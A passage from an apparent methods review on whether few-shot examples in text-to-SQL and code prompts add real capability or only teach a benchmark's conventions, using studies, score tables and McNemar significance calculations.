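Accuracy fell at every step for both models. Between the first and last collections, 44 of each model's correct answers became wrong, while two of Gemini's wrong answers and three of Claude's became correct. With half of the collection in conflict, Gemini's score fell back to within a point of its score without examples, and Claude kept about five points of its original 21.5-point gain.

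The prompt always had room for eight entries, so each conflicting entry replaced one that might have agreed. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the harm came from adding conflicting examples and how much from losing helpful ones. This hardly matters for judging a gain, because both effects depend on the convention.

On the 65 test questions from Spider, Claude scored 60.0% without examples, 80.0% with the consistent collection and 76.9% with the half-conflicting one. Most of the gain remained with the half-conflicting collection, so that part probably didn't come from the conventions for counting and ties. It could have come from another Spider convention or from a real improvement in Claude's SQL. Mixing examples cancels only the convention that the researcher chose to mix, so explaining the remaining gain requires a different test.

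These experiments have other limits. Li and colleagues tested only one model on the paired and outside questions, and they used language models rather than SQL experts to judge which queries in the pairs were defensible. Claude wrote entries for a test that it then took, although Gemini's accuracy fell in the same way. The main results come from the last version they ran, and earlier prompts with fewer examples gave smaller gaps in the same direction. They claim only the direction and rough size of the effect. The effect on a whole benchmark would be much smaller, because they selected questions where the convention changes the answer.

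### Put the convention into words

The next test replaces the examples with a sentence or two stating the convention, such as "If several rows tie for the smallest value, return only one." If this brings most of the gain, the model could already write the queries and needed only to know which one to write. *ARCS* supplies a list of its conventions so that a model can follow them instead of treating each one as an ambiguity. Testing the written rule and the examples together also helps. If adding the examples brings no further gain, they probably contributed little besides the convention.

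Rao, Swarnakar and Syed (2026), in *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL*, made this kind of comparison on a database of Chicago crimes. They gave an open model, gpt-oss-120b, a prompt with ten written rules, and the same prompt with four solved questions added. The rules included a formula for percentages and an instruction not to limit the number of rows unless the question asked for a limit. The model answered 96 questions five times with each prompt.

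Rao and colleagues gave the answers a strict score and a looser one. The strict score required the same values and columns as the reference, apart from small differences such as row order and rounding. The looser score also accepted results that a second language model judged equivalent, such as a table with one extra column. Adding the examples raised the strict score from 77.3% to 83.5%, but the looser score fell from 93.1% to 91.5%. The examples made the results match the reference more closely but did not make more of them correct. In a more elaborate version of the system, the strict score rose by 6.4 points and the looser one by 1.3.

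This fits the pattern, but the study is small. Nobody checked the judge's decisions by hand, so an overly lenient judge could have hidden a real improvement. Rao and colleagues also ran no significance tests and didn't try the examples without the rules.

Written rules can fix technical errors as well as supply a convention. In the same study, replacing a one-sentence prompt with the rules raised the looser score from 62.1% to 93.1%, and much of the gain came from a rule about quotation marks. The database's column names were in capitals, and the database system, PostgreSQL, doesn't recognise such names without double quotes. A third of the queries written with the one-sentence prompt had failed to run, mostly for this reason. A test for convention should therefore state only the choices the task leaves open and omit technical advice.

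A written rule can also fail to reproduce a gain that does come from convention. The model may interpret the rule incorrectly, or the examples may show a convention that the rule omits.

### Accept either reading

Rescoring needs no new model runs. The researcher gives credit for either reading, as Xu and colleagues did on BIRD, when rescoring the saved answers from the prompts with and without examples. If the few-shot gain shrinks, the part that disappears came from tasks where the answer without examples was already right under the other reading.

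Extra columns need a similar rule. *ARCS* gives credit to a query that returns extra columns if it also returns all the reference columns. An evaluator who accepts both tie conventions but fails every answer with an extra column will count learning which columns to return as a gain in capability.

Rescoring removes only the effect of conventions that somebody has listed, so the remaining gain may come partly from others. It can also hide a real correction if a reading it accepts is actually a mistake. Each accepted reading also gives a wrong query another chance to match by luck. The list of accepted readings should therefore be final before anyone compares the scores.

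### Compare the answers question by question

McNemar's test compares two prompts using only the questions on which they differ, meaning that one got the question right and the other got it wrong. Suppose examples correct b answers and spoil c. If they made no real difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. The exact version of the test calculates how often fair coins would give a split at least this uneven:

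```
p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + ... + C(n,m)] / 2^n

n = b + c
m = the smaller of b and c
```

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and p is 1 when b and c are equal. In Li and colleagues' paired test, b was 18 and c was 2. The sum is 1 + 20 + 190 = 211, so p is 2 × 211 / 2^20, or about 0.0004. Twenty fair coin flips would almost never split so unevenly. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses the same calculation to compare two language models on Yiddish, and leaves out the items that both models get right or both get wrong because they give no information about the difference.

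The exact McNemar test is conservative, meaning that it gives fewer false alarms than its threshold allows. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, checked it in 9,595 artificial scenarios with no real difference. At the usual 5% threshold, its false-alarm rate never exceeded 3.7%. They prefer a variant called mid-p, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact test's p-value. Its false-alarm rate also stayed below 5% in every scenario, and it needs fewer questions to detect a real difference.

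Comparing answers task by task makes small gains easier to detect. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming tasks, as an example. For two models near 50% accuracy, a difference must reach about 11 percentage points to be significant if the analysis ignores which tasks each model solved. Pairing the answers by task lowers this threshold to about 8 points, or to between 2 and 4 if the results are also averaged over many runs.

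Repeated runs matter because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. According to *evalci* (2026), when a model samples its answers at random, two of its runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. A simple check is to run the same prompt twice and compare the results as if they came from different prompts. Any difference must be noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test. With several runs per prompt, each question has an average score instead of a single right-or-wrong result, so the researcher should estimate the uncertainty by resampling questions rather than use McNemar's test.

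The test also treats questions as independent, but questions about the same database often involve the same table or the same misunderstanding. One lesson from an example could then correct ten answers, and the test would count them as ten independent pieces of evidence. Resampling whole databases instead of single questions accounts for this dependence.

Running more comparisons also makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that testing every pair of K models takes K(K−1)/2 tests, and the same holds for prompts. The four prompts described above give six pairs, and adding a fifth prompt with a written rule gives ten. Choosing the main comparison in advance is safer.

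Even a tiny p-value doesn't show what caused a difference. If a model switches from one defensible tie convention to another on 50 questions, the difference will easily be significant under McNemar's test.

### A worked case with 200 questions

Suppose a model answers 130 of 200 questions correctly without examples and 154 with them. The examples correct 27 wrong answers and make three correct ones wrong, for a net gain of 24. With p about 0.00001, chance is not a plausible explanation for the gain.

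Now suppose the researcher accepts either defensible reading. The score without examples rises to 150, because 20 answers that had failed were right under the other reading. The score with examples rises only to 156. The following table sorts the questions by how the answer changed:

| Answer without examples | With examples: matches reference | With examples: right under other reading | With examples: wrong |
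|---|---|---|---|
| Matches reference (130) | 127 | 0 | 3 |
| Right under other reading (20) | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong (50) | 9 | 0 | 41 |

Eighteen answers switched from one defensible reading to the other. This change of convention accounts for 18 of the 24 points. The other six are the net gain from nine wrong answers that became right and three right answers that became wrong.

For nine gains and three losses, the exact test gives p of about 0.15, and mid-p gives about 0.09. The six-point gain may be noise or may be real, since an approximate 95% interval for the true gain runs from a loss of one point to a gain of 13. Reporting that the examples added no capability would be as wrong as reporting that they added 24 points.

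Testing more questions would help to decide. If the three-to-one ratio held over 400 questions, there would be 18 gains and six losses, and p would be about 0.02. Reading the nine corrected answers would also help. If most of them only dropped an extra column, they belong with the other 18. If they now join the right tables or apply a condition the model had missed, the examples may have helped it do something it had been getting wrong. Running the same questions with a written rule, or with examples that use different tables, could then show what the model needed.

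## When examples supply something the model lacked

Codex's first query about Iowa's neighbours named a table that did not exist, so it was wrong under any reading of the question. Style or convention therefore can't explain why Codex improved with ten examples.

Examples can supply information that a model lacks, such as most of the answer, a fact about the database, a function that the new code has to call, or the grammar of a language the model has barely learned.

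### Near-copies of the answer

The queries for "what states border Texas" and "what states border Massachusetts" differ in one word. If the first question and its query are in the prompt and the second question is in the test, a model can answer correctly by copying the query and changing the state's name.

The usual way of dividing a dataset can put the same query, with different names in it, in both the training and test sets. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues call this a question split, because it assigns each question and its query to a set as one item. As an additional test, they proposed a query split. They replaced the names and values in every query with placeholders, grouped the queries that had become identical, and assigned each group, with all its questions, to a single set.

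On the question split, an ideal copying system that always picks the right template from the training set and fills in every name correctly would score 78% on GeoQuery and 84% on Scholar, so roughly four in five test questions have a template in the training set. On the query split, it would score zero. Systems that could write new queries also did much worse on the query split, where the best score fell from 71% to 40% on GeoQuery and from 59% to 6% on Scholar.

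Rajkumar and colleagues used the question splits for their Codex experiments. Because they drew their examples from the most frequent templates, the prompt was likely to contain the template of the test question. Removing table and column names as well as values from the GeoQuery queries leaves only 98 patterns, and the most common one covers 327 of the 877 questions, or 37%. It selects one column from one table where another column has a given value, as in a query for the cities in Alabama. *Battle of the Large Language Models* (2023), a comparison of several chatbots, used query splits to avoid sharing templates between the examples and the test questions.

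Other datasets are repetitive too. In *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?*, Li, Mimno and Jo (2026) collected 20,489 queries on 376 databases, mostly from benchmarks such as Spider and BIRD. Removing the names and values left 4,587 templates. The 140 most frequent templates covered half of the queries, and 605 (13%) covered 70%. The other 30% were spread across almost 4,000 templates. A shared template helps the model much less than a near-copy does, because the model still has to find the right tables and columns.

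Copying can be useful. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues point out that a question split is a fair test if the dataset covers everything users might want to know, because the model then only has to handle different ways of asking. A model that adapts stored queries would work well for a help desk that gets the same 50 questions in different words. But a score on this split doesn't show whether the model can combine what it has seen. A system that has learned to list Professor Smith's courses and the courses that meet on Fridays should also be able to list Professor Smith's Friday courses.

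### How far the benefit of an example reaches

Li and colleagues, who ran the experiments with matched and opposite conventions, also measured how much examples help as test questions become less like them. They started with a bank of 1,501 solved questions on 14 BIRD databases, then had language models rewrite some questions so that a chosen share of the logic was new.

The researchers measured a query's logic by the decisions it contains, such as what to count, which rows to keep and how to join the tables. A query that counts the schools in Amador county with certain lowest and highest grades contains five decisions. The same query for Alameda county shares four of them.

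For each test question, the prompt contained the three solved questions from the bank with the most words in common. The models answered the following percentages correctly:

| New logic in the test question | Questions | Gemini-3.8-Flash, no examples | Gemini-3.8-Flash, three examples | Claude-Sonnet-5, no examples | Claude-Sonnet-5, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reworded only) | 397 | 76.8 | 99.0 | 75.8 | 96.7 |
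| About a quarter | 200 | 78.0 | 90.0 | 76.5 | 90.0 |
| About half | 200 | 76.5 | 87.0 | 78.5 | 86.0 |
| About three quarters | 100 | 76.0 | 79.0 | 78.0 | 77.0 |
| Different databases | 200 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 71.0 | 76.0 |

On reworded questions, examples raised Gemini's score by 22.2 points and Claude's by 20.9. When about three quarters of the logic was new, they raised Gemini's score by 3.0 points and lowered Claude's by 1.0.

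A convention shared across BIRD should help with distant questions as well as close ones, so it can't easily explain this decline. The examples in the last row came from unrelated databases and added only three to five points, which shows roughly how much general familiarity with BIRD's queries helped these models. Most of the gain on reworded questions must have come from having the answer in the prompt.

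In the middle rows, examples still helped when half of the logic was new, adding 10.5 points for Gemini and 7.5 for Claude. Copying a whole query would not have worked there, so the models evidently reused part of a solved query and wrote the rest themselves.

The scores without examples are flat partly because Li and colleagues selected questions to make the groups equally hard. Before that, the more distant questions had tended to be harder. The group with three quarters new logic is also small, and each of its percentages is uncertain by about eight points. A search based on shared words may miss the most useful example for a distant question, but that can't explain the whole decline, because it also appeared without any search. The researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the entire bank and compared it with one trained on the same number of questions about other databases. The model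 trained on the bank led by 38.0 points on reworded questions, then by 15.5, 9.0 and 1.0 as the share of new logic grew.

A second version of the test, built from Spider, showed a similar decline at first. Three examples raised Gemini's score by 14.3 points and Claude's by 18.5 on reworded questions, but when half of the logic was new, they raised Gemini's by 2.0 and Claude's by 6.7.

### Facts about a particular database

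Examples can also help without resembling the answer, by showing how a database works. Chang and Fosler-Lussier (2023), in *How to Prompt LLMs for Text-to-SQL*, compared examples from the test question's own database with examples from a different one. They used Spider's development questions and excluded any same-database example that shared the test question's template, so changing a name was never enough. With table definitions and three sample rows per table in the prompt, a later version of Codex got these percentages right:

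| Number of examples | Same database | One other database |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.1 | 74.1 |
| 1 | 73.4 | 73.0 |
| 4 | 77.3 | 76.2 |
| 8 | 80.5 | 75.7 |
| 16 | 82.9 | 76.0 |

Sixteen examples from the same database added 8.8 points, while 16 from another database added only 1.9.

Chang and Fosler-Lussier identified part of what the model learned from the examples. A foreign key is a column that refers to rows in another table, so it shows how to join the two. Without examples, leaving the foreign keys out of a simple prompt lowered Codex's score by 1.3 points. With 16 examples from the same database, leaving them out did not lower the score, presumably because the solved queries showed the joins. Examples were a poorer substitute for sample values from the tables. Leaving those out lowered ChatGPT's score by 1.9 points, both without examples and with 16.

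The rest of the 8.8-point gain is harder to interpret. Some of Spider's conventions vary by database, such as whether to return names or ID numbers. Examples from the same database reveal these conventions along with the facts, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

Real databases require a model to learn more facts. One KaggleDBQA database records the origin of each food sample as 1 for the United States or 2 for imports. To count the samples that "come from other countries", a query has to look for 2, which nobody could work out from knowing SQL alone. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that a realistic test should allow about ten solved questions per database, since an annotator who knows SQL can write 10 to 20 in an hour.

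They fine-tuned a text-to-SQL system on such questions after giving it written descriptions of the columns and some training on the other KaggleDBQA databases. Its accuracy rose from 18.4% to 26.8%. But they scored it with exact-set match, which ignores values such as the 2 for imports and rewards queries with a familiar form. The gain is therefore only weak evidence that the system learned facts about the databases.

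Many companies have little documentation but keep logs of the queries their staff have run. Demiralp, Wenz and colleagues (2024), in *Making LLMs Work for Enterprise Data Tasks*, wrote 37 questions about 99 tables from MIT's data warehouse and checked whether GPT-4 used the right tables. It did so for 40% of the questions when given the table definitions. Adding written rules and facts about the data made no difference, but adding past queries instead raised the figure to 48%, a gain of only three questions. The choice of tables depends little on aliases or ties, so this is a fairly clean measure of knowledge about the database.

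A larger project at Amazon relied on query logs for a database with no documentation. *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (Akgül, Kapahi and Muppidi, 2026) describes users who ask about "approved time-off requests" when the relevant table has a name like `f_pto_agg`. The system used about 500,000 past queries to work out what 240 tables contained and how to join them, and it added similar past queries to the prompt as examples. On 35 test questions, data engineers preferred its SQL in 70% of cases and that of a simpler search method in 10%.

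That comparison shows the value of a better search, but not how much the logs contributed, because both methods used descriptions generated by a language model. On the public benchmark BEAVER, 95.7% of the system's queries ran without an error, compared with 60.8% for the simpler method. BEAVER has no query logs, so Akgül and colleagues used its table definitions instead.

### When the convention decides what is correct

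Suppose a retailer always reports its share of refunded orders as a percentage, 42 rather than 0.42, and its charts are built for percentages. An analyst who writes 0.42 has made a mistake, however good their SQL is. A model that learns the convention from the retailer's past queries does the job better. Li and colleagues argue for collecting an organisation's queries for this reason.

Some of these choices are closer to subject knowledge than to style. In BIRD's financial database, one reference query treats accounts as eligible for loans if a customer has the role of owner, while another looks for accounts in the loan table. A real bank would have a policy on eligibility, and a competent analyst would know it.

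This is a good argument for judging a product by how well it follows its users' conventions, but it doesn't extend far beyond their organisation. A model that has learned to write 42 from one retailer's examples needs different examples at a company that writes 0.42. No finance department's charts depend on the conventions of a benchmark like Spider, so matching them has no such practical value. The ability to pick up a convention from a few examples does carry over, but the model had that ability before anyone wrote the prompt.

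The argument also depends on the organisation having a single, sound convention. The two definitions of eligibility came from the same collection of queries, and each can pass review on its own. Li and colleagues warn that consistent examples can steer a model towards a convention that is wrong in substance.

### Context that ordinary code needs

Programs in Python and Java depend on outside facts too. In *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four models from 2024 on two benchmarks. The first consisted of 362 contest problems from the website LeetCode, which describe everything a solution needs. The second, DevEval, provided 1,427 tasks that involve writing a missing function in a real Python project. The function may have to use other parts of the project.

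Each prompt included five pieces of code that a search program had picked as the most relevant. For LeetCode they were solutions to other problems, and for DevEval they were snippets from the project. The search never returned the correct solution itself. This table gives the percentage of tasks for which the model's program passed the tests, using the best search method in each case:

| Model | LeetCode (Python), no examples | LeetCode (Python), similar problems | DevEval, no examples | DevEval, random snippets | DevEval, relevant snippets |
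|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.8 | 41.4 | 14.9 | 16.2 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.4 | 37.0 | 11.4 | 12.8 | 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 55.2 | 56.6 | 15.2 | 16.7 | 36.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 30.9 | 28.2 | 12.9 | 13.3 | 26.7 |

Solutions to similar LeetCode problems brought no significant improvement, even when they used the same type of algorithm. The models' programs also didn't become measurably more like the examples, whereas Codex adopted GeoQuery's aliases.

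On DevEval, relevant snippets more than doubled every model's score, while random ones added less than two points. Random snippets also show how Python code looks, so the models probably benefited mainly from information specific to the relevant ones.

In one task, a function had to return a string starting with `urn:xmpp:caps#`. Qwen2.5-32B left out this prefix without examples, but got the function right when given a retrieved test that contained the expected string. In another task, the model used a class that didn't exist. It stopped doing so when given a retrieved function that showed how the project made that kind of request.

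To check that such details mattered in general, the researchers added them to the prompts from a search method that had rarely found them. Each prompt gained one test of the missing function, with an input and the expected output, and the names of the functions and variables in the correct solution. This raised the four models' scores on 586 DevEval tasks by 4.4 to 8.0 points. Using names from the solution gave the models a bigger hint than a programmer would normally have, but each task had at least one other test that the prompt didn't show.

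Stating where each snippet belonged in the project also helped, because different modules can contain functions with the same name. It added between 2.2 and 3.6 points for the two Qwen models. On LeetCode, listing the functions and variables from the correct solution made no significant difference, because those problems rely on standard functions that the models had already learned, and the variables can have any names.

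Li, Chen and colleagues also found that removing descriptive names from examples lowered scores. In one unusual setup, the LeetCode prompt contained the correct solution to the problem the model had to solve. When the researchers replaced the solution's function and variable names with labels such as `function0` and `var0`, Qwen2.5-7B's score in Python fell from 86.5% to 55.5%, which shows how much the model relied on names to recognise and reuse the answer. On DevEval, where the examples were ordinary project snippets, the same change lowered the four models' scores by between 7 and 12 points.

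What the names meant mattered more than their exact form, at least on LeetCode. Replacing them with short, standard names left scores about the same or slightly higher. In most cases, common but misleading names lowered scores more than labels like `var0` did. Local variable names count as style because they don't affect what a program does, but they can still affect how much an example helps a model.

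### Languages the model barely knows

The models in these experiments had seen a great deal of SQL, Python and Java. If a model has hardly seen a language, it has few habits for the examples to select from, and they may have to supply the grammar itself. Imagine that a company has invented its own query language, and that this line finds the state with the smallest population:

```
state | least population | show state_name
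```

From this one example, a model could probably write the query for the state with the smallest area, but it would have to guess whether the query for the largest uses `most`, `greatest` or `max`. The example also doesn't show how to join two tables or what happens in a tie. Each new example could show another part of the language, so accuracy might keep rising well beyond the few examples needed to establish a convention.

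It is less clear whether models can learn this much from a prompt. Pan and colleagues found that large models could learn arbitrary labels from 16 examples, which is encouraging. But a handful of solved questions couldn't make up for GPT-3's weak SQL, and in Xie and colleagues' artificial setting, examples of a pattern missing from the training text didn't help.

Li, Chen and colleagues more recently tested how well models read unfamiliar notation. In one test, they split the correct solution in the prompt into a list of tokens. GPT-4o-mini's score in Python fell from 78.5% to 67.1%, but DeepSeek-Coder's rose from 63.5% to 79.0%. In another test, they replaced keywords and operators with English phrases. This lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 90.1% to 61.6% in Java, but only from 86.5% to 72.9% in Python. The researchers suggest that models handle altered Python better because they are more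 familiar with the language. That can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen2.5-7B lost more in Python than in Java when it was given the list of tokens.

These tests show that models can often make sense of code in a strange form. They are much weaker evidence that models can learn to write a new language, because the models still had to answer in ordinary Python or Java.

Adding more examples can also lower accuracy. Chang and Fosler-Lussier found that Codex's accuracy was still rising with 16 examples from the same database. But as they added examples from more other databases, accuracy eventually fell, dropping substantially once the prompt passed about 5,500 tokens. The accuracy of a ChatGPT version with a larger context window began to decline at about 11,000 tokens. Current models can take much longer prompts, but when teaching a model a language with hundreds of examples, it is still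 worth checking whether the later ones help.

### What separates these gains from a change of convention

When examples only change a convention, the model's original answer was already acceptable under another reading of the task. In the clearest cases above, the original answer was wrong under every reading because it named a table that did not exist or used an invented class, so these gains would remain even if scoring accepted either reading.

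The gains also differ in which tasks they affect and in what could replace the examples:

| What the examples supply | Tasks that should benefit | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| A convention | Those that leave the same choice open, even on other databases | A written rule |
| A near-copy | Those that share most of an example's logic | A stored query with blanks to fill in |
| Facts about a database | Those that use the same tables | Column descriptions, foreign keys or sample values |
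| Context from a project | Those that call the same code | Function definitions and tests |
| An unfamiliar language | Any task in that language | A manual |

The second column suggests checking whether examples from another database work just as well as local ones. If they do, the gain probably doesn't come from local knowledge, because facts about one company's tables shouldn't carry over to another database. Examples of counting from unrelated databases, for instance, changed Gemini's score by almost 30 points, depending on which convention they followed.

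The last column shows why many of these gains aren't new capability. A model that finds the imported food samples only after an example reveals the code 2 could probably already write the query, and one line of documentation would have been enough. The example changed more than style, but it supplied information rather than a new skill. Results on the questions whose logic is half new come closer to showing a skill, because the models had to combine an old query with new parts. Even there, the examples may have helped only with the half that was already in the prompt.

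## Setting a convention with examples, written rules or rewriting

Suppose a company wants every query about a largest or smallest value to return all tied rows. It can show the model example questions with queries that do this, write the rule in the prompt, or let the model write the query its own way and change it afterwards. With the table of states, any of these methods could turn a query that returns only Ada into one that returns Ada and Bor.

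A model given examples may copy some other feature of them and miss the one that mattered. A written rule is explicit, but it covers only the choices its writer thought of. Rewriting the model's output works even when the model doesn't follow its prompt, but a crude program would also change a query for a question that requires exactly one state.

### Examples that contradict each other

Companies often draw their examples from past queries written by many analysts. Reviewers usually check each query against its own question, so they won't notice when two acceptable queries follow opposite conventions. Li and colleagues found that mixing conventions cancels most of the benefit of consistent examples, and they also measured how often queries conflict in public collections.

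They compared the decisions in each query with those in other entries from the same database. Two entries overlap if at least a tenth of their decisions concern the same thing. A fine-tuned language model then flagged the overlapping pairs that seemed to settle a shared decision differently:

| Collection | Entries | Overlapping pairs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider training set (harder questions, 42 largest databases) | 3,001 | 29,210 | 0.8% |
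| BIRD development set | 1,534 | 20,245 | 5.1% |
| BIRD training set | 6,980 | 81,398 | 5.3% |
| LiveSQLBench | 270 | 203 | 18.7% |

LiveSQLBench consists of long analytical queries, and its high rate comes from only about 38 pairs. The rate also varies within BIRD, from 1.0% in a database about a student club to 22.2% in a financial one.

Most flagged pairs are not real contradictions. Li and colleagues examined 252 suspicious pairs from BIRD's database of Californian schools, using a slightly lower threshold, and found only four in which both questions requested the same thing. The rest were different questions with a similar structure.

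The rates also miss conflicts between databases, even though examples from an unrelated database can change how a model counts or handles ties. For instance, Spider's own questions and those it imported from GeoQuery follow different tie conventions, but Spider's rate of 0.8% can't reflect this because the two sets use different databases. Anyone who mixes examples from several databases should compare the examples' conventions directly.

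### Repairing a collection

Most flags are false alarms, so deleting every flagged entry is a poor remedy. Li and colleagues tried a version of this on BIRD's training set, and a model fine-tuned on the remaining entries did no better than one trained on a comparable control set.

The repair procedure uses language models to review each suspicious pair of entries in steps. If the questions ask for different things, both entries stay. If one query is wrong for its own question, that entry is removed. If both queries are defensible, the reviewing model checks them against a rulebook and removes the entry that breaks a rule. If no rule applies, both entries stay until a person decides.

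The rulebook's ten rules include preferences for distinct counts and for a single row in a tie, as well as technical rules, such as converting numbers stored as text before comparing them. No rule mentions a particular table, so they work for any database. A company that disagrees with a rule can edit it and repeat the step.

The reviewing model used a rule to settle only 38 of the 2,127 suspicious pairs in BIRD's development set. It settled another 68 by finding an error in one of the queries, kept both entries in 1,574, and failed to return a valid answer for the other 447. The most cited rule requires a query to follow any definition in its question, which is closer to correcting a mistake than to choosing a convention. For example, two BIRD questions define abnormal protein as below 6.0 or above 8.5, but one of the queries also accepts exactly 6.0 and 8.5.

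A separate audit of individual entries accounted for most of the removals. A small Qwen model fine-tuned on the repaired training set was on average 2.6 points more accurate than one fine-tuned on a random subset of the same size. The repair mostly removed plain errors, so this gain is only weak evidence that consistency helps.

Li and colleagues' index of a collection's health gives equal credit to examples that always count rows and examples that always count distinct items, so the company still has to choose which convention to use.

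### Writing the convention down

The benchmark *ARCS*, whose questions are deliberately ambiguous, puts six conventions in the model's prompt and compares them to a user's global preference settings.

Li and colleagues wrote their rulebook for repairing examples, but most of its rules could go in a prompt too. On the choices that affect scores most often, the two lists have little in common:

| Choice | *ARCS* | Li and colleagues |
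|---|---|---|
| Ties for the largest or smallest value | Return all tied objects | Keep one row, unless the question asks for all |
| Percentages | Do not multiply by 100 | No rule |
| Counting after a join | No rule | Count distinct items, unless the question is about occurrences, such as transactions |
| Names or ID numbers | Names, if available | No rule |
| Rounding | Not needed | No rule |
| Extra columns | Allowed if the question mentions them | No rule |

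The two lists give opposite rules for ties, and each omits choices that the other covers. A team that adopted either one could still get percentages from its model as 0.42 in some queries and 42 in others, or counts that sometimes include repeated values and sometimes only distinct ones. A sensible way to write such a list is to look through the team's own queries for choices that analysts have made differently.

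Models given written conventions still make many other errors. With the *ARCS* list in its prompt and every ambiguity resolved, GPT-6 Sol wrote correct queries for 74.6% of the tasks, the best result among the models tested. *ARCS* doesn't report results without the list.

### Rules in a production system

*From Benchmarks to Production* (Sehanobish, Coelho and colleagues, 2026) describes FLINT, which answers questions about financial data for customers of Kensho Technologies. Its users leave many conventions unstated. For example, "stock price" means the closing price, "revenue" means annual revenue, and a comparison between countries requires converting currencies. Experts wrote rules like these into FLINT's prompts and also wrote a bank of solved questions, from which the system retrieves the three most similar examples for each new question.

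The researchers tested FLINT on 221 questions about company finances and 138 about transactions such as mergers, then removed one component at a time. These are the percentages it answered correctly:

| Component removed | Finances | Transactions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8 | 65.2 |
| Search for the right ID numbers | 54.8 | 33.3 |
| Solved examples | 57.9 | 40.6 |
| Selection of tables and columns | 65.2 | 50.7 |
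| Second attempt after a failed query | 67.9 | 55.1 |

Even with the rules in place, the examples added 10.9 points on finances and 24.6 on transactions, though the banks contained only 27 and 18 examples. Each example also shows how to join the tables, often through a chain of six or more, so the gain reflects much more than convention.

Sehanobish and colleagues never tested FLINT with only the rules removed. The closest comparison is with their versions of two older methods, DAIL-SQL and DIN-SQL, which used FLINT's examples and its search for ID numbers but had generic instructions. These scored 32% to 34% on finances and 37% to 40% on transactions, far below FLINT. The researchers attribute the gap largely to domain knowledge in the prompts. The rules probably helped a great deal, but the older methods also structured their prompts differently, and one had no second attempt. FLINT's prompts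 also help the model choose between similar entries, such as total and net revenue, partly by giving it knowledge of the database.

Sehanobish and colleagues report, without giving figures, that once a bank has a small but varied set of examples, making a rule more precise tends to help more than adding another example. They also report that writing the two banks took about 12 and 18 hours of expert time, compared with four to eight hours for the instructions and sample reasoning for a complex database.

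A rule that makes results easier to understand can still lower a score. FLINT's instructions call for columns that give context, such as the company's name and the currency. In a manual audit, many of its failures had the right values but an extra or missing column that didn't matter. Accepting those answers would raise its accuracy to about 85% on finances and 76% on transactions.

### Rewriting the query afterwards

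When only style needs to change, a formatting program is often enough, as it was for GeoQuery's aliases. A program can change indentation or quotation marks in Python just as easily. Conventions are harder to rewrite safely because the change can alter the answer.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenSearch-SQL*, rewrote conventions to match a benchmark. Their system of the same name used GPT-4o and ranked first on BIRD when they submitted it. After the model writes a query, OpenSearch-SQL can apply three kinds of "alignment", using a language model and fixed rules:

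- **Agent alignment** corrects names and values, for example by changing `John` to `JOHN` if the database stores it in capitals.
- **Function alignment** repairs misused functions and removes unnecessary joins.
- **Style alignment** adjusts the query to the dataset's habits, such as its use of `IS NOT NULL` and its choice between `MAX` and `LIMIT 1`.

The capital letters in `JOHN` are a fact about the data, and a query that gets them wrong finds nothing. The choice between `MAX` and `LIMIT 1` is a convention about ties. Adding `IS NOT NULL`, which excludes missing values, can correct a query or leave its result unchanged. In Xie and colleagues' example, the step adds it to a query that sorts scores from highest to lowest and keeps the top row. SQLite already puts missing values last in that order, so it makes no difference unless every score is missing. It could matter in a query that sorts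 from lowest to highest, as in the question about the smallest population.

Before the model writes its query, another step links phrases in the question to the columns the query should return. This step is meant to make the query's columns match the number and order the dataset expects.

To measure what each part contributed, Xie and colleagues removed them in turn and tested the system on BIRD Mini-Dev. The system writes several queries per question, corrects those that fail, and then picks the result that most of them agree on. The table gives accuracy in percent at each stage:

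| Version | First query | After correction | After voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 65.8 | 68.2 | 70.6 |
| Without the three alignments | 65.8 | 67.0 | 69.6 |
| Without matching columns to the question | 62.8 | 67.6 | 68.6 |
| Without examples when writing the query | 60.4 | 63.0 | 66.0 |

The three alignments together added 1.0 point to the final score, or about five questions out of 500. The experiment doesn't separate style alignment from the other two, and a difference this small could be noise. The examples added 4.6 points. They came from BIRD's training set, with reasoning added by a language model, and the system still scored 69.2% when the examples didn't include the reasoning. BIRD's examples also show its conventions, so style alignment might matter more without them.

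Even a small gain can matter on a leaderboard. On BIRD's test set, OpenSearch-SQL scored 72.28%, only 0.45 points ahead of the next system in the paper's comparison. If some of that lead came from style alignment, that part would reflect how well the developers had learned BIRD's conventions. Keeping the test answers secret prevents a system from memorising them, but developers can still learn the conventions from the public queries, and the test queries probably follow the same ones.

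The system beat CHESS by 4.3 points on BIRD's development set, but on Spider, where Xie and colleagues changed only what the data format required, it scored 87.1% and CHESS scored 87.2%. Some of its advantage may be specific to BIRD, although Spider's easier questions also leave less room for systems to differ.

A company could use the same kind of step to enforce its own convention, which would benefit its users. The program would need the question as well as the query. Otherwise it would add tied rows when a user had asked for exactly one row, or remove them when a user had asked for all of them.

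### Examples and instructions in a Python task

A direct comparison of examples and instructions comes from Bohr (2025), in *Show and Tell*, who tried to make Gemini 2.5 Pro write shorter Python programs. The model had to write a command-line tool that reads data files, checks their columns, calculates a few statistics and saves the results. Bohr ran 160 sessions, 40 with each of four prompts:

- **Control:** no guidance on style.
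- **Examples:** two very short Python functions, presented as good code.
- **Instructions:** a request for minimal code, without unnecessary error checks or documentation, ending "Write the minimum code that works."
- **Combined:** the instructions and the examples.

After the first answer, Bohr showed the model its own program and asked it to improve the code's readability, maintainability and error handling. This request was the same in every session. Of the 320 programs, 317 passed a basic test, so the prompts changed the style but had little effect on correctness.

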